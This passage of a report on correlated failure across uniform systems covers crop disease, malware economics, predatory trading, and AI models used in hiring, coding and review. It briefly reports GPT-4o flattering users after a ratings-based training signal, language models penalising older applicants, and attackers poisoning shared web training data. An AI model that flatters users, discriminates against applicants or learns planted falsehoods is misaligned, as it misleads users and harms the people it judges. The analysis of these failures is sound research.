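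The pymetrics algorithms were not foundation models, and most of them differed from one position to the next. They shared an input, because the company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. The effect was also limited. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, each applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. In a simulation of more realistic choices, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

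In a similar test by Bone and colleagues, ten language models from ten developers chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same applicant in 17.3% of cases. The figure was 5.6% for earlier versions of the same models, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If each model had independently rejected half the applicants, the figure would have been about 1%.

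Much of this increase may be desirable. After the extra training, the models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, so they agreed more about who was better suited to the job. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. When applications were nearly identical, 20.1% of applicants who appeared to be over 45 were rejected by at least nine models, compared with 14.5% of those who appeared to be under 35. An older applicant could therefore face the same bias at ten employers, even if each had chosen a different supplier.

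### From test questions to real failures

Most of these studies used test questions, and models that agree on a test may not fail together in use. A company that builds on a foundation model adds its own instructions and documents, and often has software or staff check the results. Two companies with the same model may therefore make different mistakes, and some shared mistakes will never reach a customer. But test questions may understate the danger from attackers, who look for inputs that work on several models. Researchers have not yet measured how much companies' own additions reduce the correlation between their systems.

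Failures of a single widely used model are easier to document. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used each week. The new version flattered users and encouraged doubtful or impulsive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its standard pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because everyone received the model from one company, the fault spread within days, but OpenAI could also restore the old version for everyone at once.

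Rival AI services can also fail together when their models are working properly. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. Cloudflare reported that one of its files had doubled in size and crashed the software that handled its customers' traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Someone who kept a Claude account as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both, even if the two models made very different errors.

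## Why do attackers and parasites seek out what is common?

An accidental fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable in November 2025. The fault would have been just as likely if Cloudflare had served half as many websites. But an attacker who wanted to interrupt many services at once would have had good reason to target a company that so many of them used.

Uniformity does more harm when failures come from exploiters than when they come from chance. Suppose 100 computers run the same program, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. On average, one computer a year fails. If the computers are instead split evenly among ten programs, each with an independent 1% risk, ten computers fail about once a decade, and the average is still one a year. Variety makes chance losses smaller and more frequent but does not reduce their total. Exploiters, such as fungi,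 thieves and rival traders, are more likely to attack what is common, so uniformity increases both the average and the worst loss from them.

### How wide planting favours a new strain

Natural selection favours fungi that can attack the most common variety of wheat, even though a fungus cannot choose its target. Wheat rusts are fungi that infect living wheat and feed on it, using proteins called effectors to weaken the plant's defences. Some varieties have a resistance gene that lets the plant recognise one effector and stop the infection. Breeders like such genes because they give complete protection and are easy to work with, according to *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection*. But a rust that alters the effector, or stops making it, can escape recognition.

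Suppose a variety with one such gene covers 90% of a region's wheat and spores land at random. An ordinary spore can infect only the other 10% of plants, while a mutant that overcomes the gene can infect every plant and so leaves ten times as many offspring. The table shows how long the mutant would take to grow from one spore in a million to half of all spores.

| Share of wheat with the gene | Mutant's advantage per generation | Generations needed |
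| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 131 |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 |
| 90% | 10 times | 6 |

The corn blight fungus went through a dozen generations a season in 1970. At that pace, the mutant would need about eleven seasons in the first case and half a season in the last.

The mutation may also make the fungus less infectious, because the lost effector helped it infect plants. If the mutant is 20% less infectious, it spreads only where more than 20% of the wheat has the resistance gene. Below that share, ordinary spores do better and the resistance gene keeps working.

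Biologists call it frequency-dependent selection when a type's success depends on how common it is. In wild plant populations, this tends to preserve variety because diseases adapt to the common plants, so rare ones do better until they become common themselves. Farmers interrupt this process when they all replant with whichever variety did best last year.

Recent changes in European wheat rust may be an example of a fungus escaping recognition. Between 2020 and 2022, three new races of yellow rust made up 60–70% of the European samples that a reference laboratory analysed. They are called Kalmar, Amboise and Benchmark, after the wheat varieties on which they were first found. Domingues Carvalho, Savva and colleagues (2026), in *Virulence gains in the Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici PstS10 lineage*, found that one gene that appears to make an effector was no longer active in most Kalmar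 and Amboise samples. When the researchers suppressed this gene in a rust that normally could not attack Kalmar wheat, the rust infected the wheat much more heavily. They have not yet found the matching resistance gene in the wheat.

### Boom and bust in wheat

Plant scientists describe the usual history of a single resistance gene as "boom and bust". The gene works, so farmers plant it widely, and then a strain of the disease that can overcome it spreads through the crop. In the 1970s, breeders put a gene called *Sr31* into wheat across the Americas, Europe and Asia, and stem rust nearly disappeared for two decades. In 1998, a race of stem rust that could overcome the gene emerged in Uganda. Domingues Carvalho and colleagues write that this race, called Ug99, left up to 80% of the world's wheat varieties vulnerable.

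Ethiopia went through the cycle faster. In 2010 an epidemic of stripe rust (also called yellow rust) struck the widely planted varieties Kubsa and Galema. Farmers switched to Digalu, which resisted the race that caused the epidemic, and the disease declined. But in 2012 a new race of stem rust reached the country and overcame the gene that had protected Digalu from stem rust. The outbreak of 2013 cut yields by about half on average. In 2016 a new race of stripe rust arrived, and surveyors found the disease in more than 90% of the Digalu fields they checked.

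Meyer, Bacha and colleagues (2021), in *Wheat rust epidemics damage Ethiopian wheat production*, estimate that stem rust cost Ethiopia about $170 million in 2014, or 10% of the value of its wheat. They also report that breeders had released more than 130 varieties over six decades, but fewer than 20 covered most of the wheat land in any year.

Both races that defeated Digalu came from abroad, so Digalu's popularity in Ethiopia probably did not create them, but it gave them more to feed on once they arrived. Similarly, Race T's toxin gave it a large advantage only because so much American corn had T cytoplasm.

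The bust is not inevitable. *Wheat Rust Diseases*, a 2026 review, lists resistance genes such as *Lr34* and *Sr2* that act against several rusts and have worked for decades in many environments. *Low Amplitude Boom-and-Bust Cycles Define the Septoria Nodorum Blotch Interaction* (Phan, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes much milder cycles in another wheat fungus, based on Western Australian samples from a 44-year period.

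A widely used defence can become the target. When Victoria oats detect rust, they kill their own infected cells, which starves the rust fungus because it needs living tissue. Condon and colleagues explain that the toxin that ruined these oats in the 1940s triggered the same response, which helped another fungus that feeds on dead tissue. The Witty worm likewise infected computers through the firewalls meant to protect them.

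### When is a type worth attacking?

People can choose their targets, so a simple rule describes what a profit-seeking attacker would do. If a type makes up a share s of a population, the whole population is worth V to the attacker, and finding a usable flaw costs C, the attack pays when

s × V > C.

Suppose V is 100 and C is 10. Only types with a share above 10% are worth attacking, so a population split equally among ten types is just safe. If C falls to 1, each type is still worth 10 to an attacker, who can now break all ten for what one used to cost.

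| Cost of finding a flaw | Types worth attacking | Equal types needed to deter attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Above 10% | 10 |
| 1 | Above 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 |

Variety deters attackers only while attacks are expensive. Once attacks become cheap, having ten types instead of one still limits the damage from any single flaw, but it no longer discourages attackers.

The rule leaves out several things. An attacker may not collect the full value, and may care about one victim rather than many. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files will study whatever software the ministry uses, even if nobody else has it. Someone who attacks for fun or revenge may not need a profit. An attacker with limited time may also pass over a profitable target for a more profitable one.

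### Did Macs stay safe because they were rare?

O'Donnell (2008) used this kind of comparison to predict when criminals would start writing malware for Apple's Macs. At the time, nearly all malware attacked Windows. The security researcher Charlie Miller called the Mac "safer, but less secure", like a farmhouse in the country with no locks (SecurityWeek's *Don’t Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story*).

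O'Donnell assumed that every Windows user had antivirus software that stopped 80% of new malware, that no Mac user had any, and that all computers were equally valuable. If Macs make up a share m of all computers, an attack on Windows reaches 0.2 × (1 − m) of all computers and an attack on Macs reaches m. The two are equal when m is one-sixth, or about 17%. Below that share, a criminal does better by continuing to attack Windows.

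The prediction looked plausible for a few years, until a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs in April 2012. According to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), commentators had been forecasting a wave of Mac malware since 2004, but none had come. Rik Farrow (2012), in *Musings*, put the Mac's share at the time of Flashback at about 11%, well below O'Donnell's threshold.

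O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had improved, which made Windows a worse target. An article on the news site MacSurfer redid the calculation with a detection rate of 93%, the lowest in a recent test, and got a threshold of about 6.5%. This only partly fixes the model, because Macs already made up 7.4% of computer sales in early 2009, according to TUAW, so the attacks should have started about three years before Flashback. With the best antivirus program in the test, which caught 99.7% of malware, the threshold would be 0.3%. Because the threshold ranges from 0.3% to 17% under reasonable assumptions, the model is not much use for predicting when attacks will start.

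The delay may be partly due to something O'Donnell left out, the effort of building attack tools. Criminals could buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows, but Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported in 2012 that there was no real market in such tools for Macs, so attackers had to build their own. The Mac's market share may also have been the wrong measure, because Flashback got in through a flaw in Java, which Windows computers also used. Java's maker, Oracle, had already fixed the flaw, but Apple took another 48 days to release the fix for Macs. Attackers could therefore use a known weakness instead of finding a new one in Apple's own code.

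Mac malware has since become an ordinary business. Marist's *The State of macOS Malware in 2025* puts the Mac's share of desktop computers at about 13%, still below one-sixth. Wardle (2026), in *The Mac Malware of 2025*, describes a steady supply of new "stealers", programs that copy passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Their developers usually sell them to other criminals, who spread them. The security company Moonlock found that the monthly price of a basic stealer had fallen from $3,000 to $1,000 (MacTech, 2025), though Moonlock sells protection for Macs and so has a reason to emphasise the threat. A rental market would explain why a 13% share is now enough to attract malware developers, because they can recover the cost of a program from many customers.

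Some of these programs do not need a software flaw. Sellers (2026), in *New macOS malware dubbed 'ClickLock Stealer' discovered*, describes one that shows fake system messages until the user gives up and types a password. It exploits a habit that Mac and Windows users share, so choosing the rarer computer offers little protection.

### Traders who profit from a forced sale

In financial markets, a trader can profit just by knowing that someone else has to sell, without finding a flaw in anything. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, show mathematically why other large traders may then sell the same asset and buy it back later, even though buying instead would have steadied the price.

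Suppose a fund in trouble must sell 10 million shares, and every million shares sold lowers the price by $1. If the fund sells alone, the price drops from $100 to $90 and the fund receives an average of $95 a share. If a rival that owns 10 million of the same shares also sells at the same pace, the price drops to $80 and both receive an average of $90. The rival then buys its shares back as the price climbs to $90, paying an average of $85. It ends up with as many shares as before and an extra $50 million, which is how much its selling cost the fund.

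Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that predatory trading is profitable when trades move the price a lot and when the troubled fund's holdings are large compared with what other traders can buy. The falling price may also push a second fund into trouble, which gives the predators another forced seller. A trader can even profit by causing the first crisis.

Predatory traders benefit when many funds follow the same strategy. They have to know what a victim owns, which is easier to guess when many funds hold the same stocks. A fall in the price of those stocks also hurts all of the funds, so more of them may be forced to sell.

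Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite real cases that are suggestive but mostly anecdotal. Business Week reported that Goldman Sachs and others sold the assets that Long-Term Capital Management needed to sell in 1998, and a later study found that floor traders in Chicago had exploited knowledge of the fund's positions. For August 2007, Khandani and Lo's price data cannot distinguish predatory traders from funds that were forced to unwind their positions, because both would have pushed prices the same way.

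Regulators would need to know what funds hold to see how crowded a strategy is, but publishing the holdings would show predatory traders which funds to target. Brunnermeier and Pedersen count this risk as an argument against very strict disclosure rules.

### How the rule applies to AI

Attacks that work on one AI model often work on others, so the share in the decision rule is the combined share of all the models with the same weakness. This can be much larger than any one company's share. Suppose four models each have a quarter of the market, the whole market is worth 100 to an attacker and an attack costs 30. An attack that works on only one model is worth 25, which is less than it costs, but an attack that works on three is worth 75.

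Widely used training data is an attractive target for a similar reason. Publishing a false web page takes the same effort whether one developer collects it or ten do, but the possible gain grows with every model that learns from it. A fraudster might want AI systems to recommend a fake product, and a government might want them to repeat its version of a war. Either could try to reach several rival developers at once through public archives such as Common Crawl. Developers filter their data, and an outsider cannot know what a model will learn from any one page, but an attempt that takes almost no effort can be worth making even if it will probably fail.

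AI is also making ordinary software easier to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and at first gave it only to selected organisations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A less common system's rarity gives its users little protection if one model can attack rare and common systems alike.

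Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the work of finding a flaw from that of writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier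 tools.

These results suggest that exploits have become cheaper, but Epoch AI gives no price for one, so they don't show by how much. Tests can also overstate what an attacker could do against a careful defender. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the researchers could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

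Even a moderate drop in the effort needed to attack rare systems could make them less safe. Macs were protected before 2012 partly because criminals had to learn a new system and build new tools to attack them. An AI model that can already work with many systems could do much of that work for them.

### Can defenders use the same tools?

Defenders can search for flaws with the same models, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says the programme limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, said leading AI models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms.

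Popularity helps defenders because one repair to a common program can protect everyone who uses it. A search for flaws that would be too expensive for a single customer is therefore easy to justify for the whole group. Defenders can also make an attack unprofitable without reducing a product's share, by making flaws more expensive to find. In the earlier example, a type with a 40% share is not worth attacking if finding a flaw in it costs more than 40.

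However, the repair has to reach users before attackers strike. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, people would have to install patches much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Many organisations were slow to patch after Code Red and Log4Shell.

Less common software may benefit least from searches for flaws. Project Glasswing started with large companies, whose products have the most users and already receive the most checking. A small supplier may not be able to pay for a similar search, and its customers may not know they need one. As attacks become cheaper, the supplier's product could become worth attacking before anyone has paid to look for its flaws.

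## Does diversity prevent common failures, and what does it cost?

Diversity can prevent many shared failures, but only if the systems differ in whatever makes them fail. Chinese farmers controlled a serious rice disease by planting resistant and susceptible varieties together. But programmers who worked separately on one task still made many of the same mistakes, and different AI models also share many mistakes. Diversity can also be expensive and reduce accuracy, so it is not always worth it.

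### Rice mixtures in Yunnan

Farmers in Yunnan, in southwestern China, grew a valuable sticky rice that was susceptible to blast, the major disease of rice. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) tested whether planting this rice among resistant hybrids would protect it. Theory suggested that mixtures work best over large areas, but nobody had good experimental data. The researchers persuaded farmers to diversify all the rice fields in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept some single-variety plots for comparison.

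The susceptible varieties had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots. By the end of the second year, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide, according to ECHO, an agricultural development organisation. Rice Today, a magazine on rice research, reported that planting mixtures then spread to other provinces.

An example shows why a mixture can have such a large effect. Suppose that in a field of susceptible rice, each infected plant infects four others. In a mixture where only one plant in five is susceptible and spores land at random, each infected plant infects an average of 0.8 others. A single infection then leads to about five in total, and the outbreak dies out.

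The yield figure covers only the susceptible varieties, so it does not show how much more rice a whole field produced. The glutinous plants were also taller than their neighbours and may have caught more light, which would have raised their yield even without disease. Some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast.

### Does mixing work for other crops and diseases?

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined the results of 102 studies of parasites and diseases. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced infection by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other plants and animals, though results varied widely. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 11 wheat studies, which found that mixtures of varieties had 28% less stem rust on average than single varieties, but some mixtures had more.

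Crops may benefit more because breeders often rely on single genes for resistance and know which varieties have them, so researchers can choose a mixture they expect to work. They can't do this for a disease nobody has seen, so the 50% figure probably overstates how well an arbitrary mixture would protect against one.

Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent link between diversity and infection in surveys of wild populations. Diversity may still protect wild species. Parasites adapt to common types, so heavy infection can make a population more diverse. A survey may then find the most parasites where diversity is highest, even if diversity is reducing infection.

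Genetic variety did not save the American chestnut from a fungus that probably arrived on imported Asian chestnuts. People first noticed the disease in New York in 1904, and within about fifty years it had killed several billion trees. Asian chestnuts resist the fungus much better, so a forest that included them would have kept some healthy chestnuts.

### Making copies of one program differ

Address randomisation makes copies of the same program harder to attack by loading their code at different places in memory. An attack that exploits a buffer overflow often has to direct the computer to code at a particular address. In older versions of Windows, the same piece of system code usually sat at the same address on every machine, so an attacker could find the address once and use it everywhere. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, began loading such code at one of 256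 positions, chosen at random each time the computer started. Later versions added many more positions.

A worm that guesses the randomised position will be right on about one machine in 256, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program under attack. If a worm like Slammer had faced this defence on 75,000 vulnerable machines, and crashed programs had stayed down, it would have taken over only about 300 of them. The program would have crashed on the rest, so randomisation would have prevented most of the break-ins but not the disruption.

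This kind of diversity places almost no burden on users, because they all run the same software and install the same patches, and staff need no extra training. But attackers can get around it by finding a second flaw that reveals where the code is, or by using a component that the system does not randomise. It also does not protect against accidents such as the faulty CrowdStrike update, because that fault did not depend on an attacker guessing an address.

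### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a stronger form of diversity called N-version programming. Several programmers each write their own version of a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

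Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and did not allow them to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

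The programs were very reliable. Of the 23 that were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same error in geometry. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact mathematics, but the programs used limited precision, so comparing cosines gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not prevent many shared failures.

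*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. The 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many programs, in all three languages, calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points.

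Voting still helped, because it corrected errors that only one program made. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a group of three failed 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so voting offered much less improvement over the typical program. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, with a maximum of 419. This suggests that nearly all of them failed because at least two members shared the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

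### What does diversity cost?

Studies that Gibson and Nguyen cite found that mixtures of crop varieties yield 2% to 4% more on average than single varieties. But a farmer who already knows the best variety for a field may lose yield by adding others. Mixtures can also be harder to harvest. Yunnan's farmers could easily keep the two kinds of rice apart because they cut it by hand, but a farmer with a large harvesting machine might not be able to.

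The main cost of diversity in software used to be writing the code. Writing N independent versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as writing one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code. This limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems. AI has made code much cheaper to write, but someone still has to maintain every version and decide what to do when their outputs differ.

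More systems also give attackers more ways in, as Schneier argued about mixed networks. Suppose a company can use one system or three, and each has an independent 5% chance of a break-in per year. If the company stores the same secret on all three, the chance that someone steals it rises from 5% to about 14%. If it needs only one system to keep working, the chance of losing every system falls from 5% to about one in 8,000. Any flaw the three systems share would raise the chance of losing them all.

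### Are the famous failures typical?

People remember the corn blight and the Windows worms because they did so much damage. Uniform crops and computer systems that cause no trouble get little attention, so a list of famous disasters makes monocultures seem to fail more often than they do. The Gros Michel banana supported a profitable export trade for decades after Panama disease reached Central America. American corn yields have more than doubled since the 1970 blight, and that year hardly stands out in the long-term record.

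Planned experiments largely avoid this bias, because researchers choose the fields before they know which will become diseased. Their results support mixing, though the benefits are smaller than the famous failures might suggest. But most last only a few seasons, so they are unlikely to include a once-in-fifty-years disaster.

A good average record also does not settle how much risk to accept. Suppose a uniform crop yields 5% more than a mixed one in a normal year but has a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing half its harvest, while the mixed crop has no such risk. The uniform crop still yields about 4% more on average. A country with large grain reserves might sensibly choose it, but a country without them could face famine in a bad year. The uniform crop also has about a two-thirds chance of going twenty years without such a loss, so a good twenty-year record is only weak evidence of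 safety.

This argument does not prove that diversity is the best protection. The country with the uniform crop could sell its extra grain in good years and spend the money on reserves, like the stocks that protected American shoppers in 1970. Reserves help less when people cannot store what they would lose, such as a hospital's ability to treat patients today.

### Do mixed groups of AI models make fewer mistakes?

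The simplest way to combine AI models is to ask several the same question and take the most common answer. This can do worse than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

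Adding a different model often means adding a worse one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had one model combine six answers. When the answers came from six different models, a judge preferred the result to a standard answer 59.1% of the time. When all six came from the best of those models, the figure was 65.7%. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found a similar problem when small models debated their answers. In six of eight comparisons, mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of their better model.

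Comparisons between equally good groups are more favourable to diversity. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when their quality was matched. Tieman and Markou picked groups of models whose outputs suggested they produced answers in different ways, and compared them with equally capable groups. The varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, but the gains were mostly small. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per hundred questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per hundred, on a very difficult test, but the varied groups also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered on that test.

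In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Yet the single-model groups were fully correct more often, 94% of the time compared with 91%. A group of very good programs can outperform a more varied group even if it gains less from voting.

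*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that diversity helps only if the model or rule that chooses between answers is good enough. Otherwise, a wider range of answers gives it more chances to pick a bad one.

### Should a different model check the work?

A model may be a poor judge of its own mistakes. In a test with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even without being told who had written them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models as both problem-solvers and checkers on nine sets of tasks, and found that checking helped most when the two models came from different families. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

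Tests with newer models suggest that the reviewer's skill may matter as much as its difference from the writer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 tasks. A reviewer then read each program without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows how often the final version was correct.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
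| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped the most, but it beat GPT-5.5's review of its own programs by only six tasks. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13 that had been correct. The best choice was to have Claude write the program without a review, which cost about 23 cents a task, compared with 44 cents for GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer.

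In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had probably written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude. The comparison is also less certain because the records of Claude's reviews were incomplete.

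Companies already sell this kind of review. GitHub added a GPT-5.4 reviewer to its coding assistant and reported that it closed about three-quarters of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. GitHub was testing its own product. It also did not report how well a second copy of Sonnet would have done as the reviewer, so the result shows that review helped but not that the reviewer had to be a different model.

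### What kind of difference would be useful for AI?

The right kind of diversity depends on the failure someone wants to prevent. A second provider can protect against one company's faulty update, but its model may have learned the same false claim from the same web pages. Different training data would address that problem better, but it might not prevent a shared bias that comes from later training. Later training made models more alike in the hiring test by Bone and colleagues. Developers would have to change the training method or the grader to avoid such a bias.

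Two models can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An office could similarly have two models read each invoice, and have a person check it if they disagree. Suppose each model misreads 10% of invoices, and on 4% of invoices both make the same mistake. If they never make different mistakes on the same invoice, the office accepts wrong readings on 4% of invoices, instead of 10% with one model, and a person has to check 12%.

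The remaining 4% need a check that does not share the models' weakness. A simple program can test whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, and the office can compare the bank account number with one the supplier gave earlier. Developers can run code on cases with known answers, which Xiang and colleagues did not let their reviewers do. These checks can also miss errors, and a test that a model wrote may repeat the mistake in the code. But they can stop a wrong answer even when no available model can produce the right one.

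## How did these systems recover, and could AI users switch as fast?

By the second planting season after the 1970 blight, American farmers could again buy enough resistant corn seed. They replaced the type that failed with one that seed companies already had when the blight struck, and mild weather in 1971 gave the companies time to grow more of it. AI users can sometimes switch models in seconds, but only if they notice the failure and have a substitute that does not share it.

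### Half a crop of safe seed

Seed companies could remedy the blight by going back to normal cytoplasm and pulling the tassels off by hand. They still had the breeding lines for this, and Pioneer had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to T cytoplasm. Terry Williams told Shike about giving a parent enough of that seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana in 1970. The healthy field stood out so much that farmers travelled to see it.

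But the companies did not have enough normal seed. Lancaster Farming's *Good Pa. Corn Crop Forecast in 1971* (1970) reported that December that, by the seed trade's figures, 22% of the seed for 1971 was normal, 40% had T cytoplasm and 38% was a blend of the two. If the blends were half and half, about 41% of the plants would have had normal cytoplasm. One Midwestern farmer quoted by Doyle could not find the half of his blend that was supposed to be healthy.

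Companies labelled the bags N, T or B so that farmers knew what they were buying. They grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, and sent much of the resistant seed to southern states, hoping to stop the fungus from spreading north. They sold T seed in western and northern states, where dry or cool weather had limited the blight in 1970. This made the supply of resistant seed go further, because the farmers at lowest risk could wait another year for it.

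During the shortage, some farmers paid two or three times the normal price for resistant seed on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload. Companies released new hybrids without the usual lengthy testing. Farmers who could not get resistant hybrids sometimes planted kernels from an earlier hybrid crop, which yield less because the benefit of crossing two lines fades in the next generation. *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test* (Poneleit and Evans, 1971) compared four hybrids with their own second-generation seed. In the test, the second generation yielded 17% to 42% less.

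The shortage lasted only a year because corn multiplies quickly. Raising the share of normal seed from 22% to 100% takes a 4.5-fold increase, and a single ear carries hundreds of kernels.

### Was it the seed or the weather?

In *The Corn Blight of 1970*, Pataky (2020) credits the recovery to research. Plant pathologists identified the cause and a likely solution while the epidemic was still spreading. Two years later, after one cycle of seed production, the average corn yield was 10% above the previous record. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* also praises this research and stresses that the epidemic lasted a single year.

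But yields had recovered before the new seed was plentiful. USDA's *Field Crops* (1977) gives final figures of 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969, 72.4 in 1970, 88.1 in 1971 and 97.0 in 1972.

Bauer called weather the most important influence on how severe the blight was in 1971. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant ten days to two weeks early, which meant much of the corn was nearly mature before the infection became serious. Cool, dry weather then slowed the fungus. *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Results*, by Johannsen and Bauer, describes a seven-state survey in which observers checked fields every two weeks. In late August, about 20% of the corn had moderate or severe blight, and less than 5% had very severe blight. About another 55% had slight or mild infections, so the fungus was widespread and might have done much more damage in a warmer, wetter summer.

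The Kentucky trial is a fairer test of the seed because it exposed both kinds of corn to the same weather. Three hybrids with T cytoplasm yielded 73, 89 and 97 bushels an acre, while all the entries averaged 129. The worst of the three was already a weak hybrid, but the trial's two-year averages imply that it yielded about 109 bushels in 1969. Growing conditions in 1971 were nearly ideal, yet the blight severely damaged susceptible plants. Poneleit and Evans concluded that Kentucky had less trouble than in 1970 mainly because most farmers had planted resistant seed.

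Bauer found that the worst infections in the Corn Belt in 1971 were where farmers had planted very little T seed. This does not mean the resistant seed failed. Those farmers had chosen it because the blight had hit them hard the year before, so the fungus was probably most abundant there.

The two explanations are compatible. Weather probably prevented a second disaster in the Corn Belt in 1971, when resistant seed was scarce. Resistant seed protected crops farther south that year and everywhere from 1972. National yields alone are not enough to separate the two effects. In 1974, a year of drought and early frost, the yield fell to 71.9 bushels, slightly below the yield in the blight year, although companies had stopped using T cytoplasm.

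### Did corn become more diverse?

The industry removed the faulty component but did much less to widen the crop's genetic base. According to Doyle, six inbred lines accounted for 43% of corn land by the mid-1980s, down from 71% in 1969, if the two figures measure the same thing. Heistad described the effort to increase diversity as partly successful. He reported that breeders readily admitted their varieties relied on much the same seed, because farmers needed the highest yields.

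Stephen Smith, a plant scientist at Pioneer, told Heistad that this was less dangerous than it looked, because breeders who kept diverse stocks could create new varieties when a disease appeared. The diversity would then serve as a backup but would not protect crops already in the field. This works for a problem like T cytoplasm, where the old lines only had to be multiplied. It works less well if the resistance exists only in wild relatives, because breeding it into a modern crop takes years.

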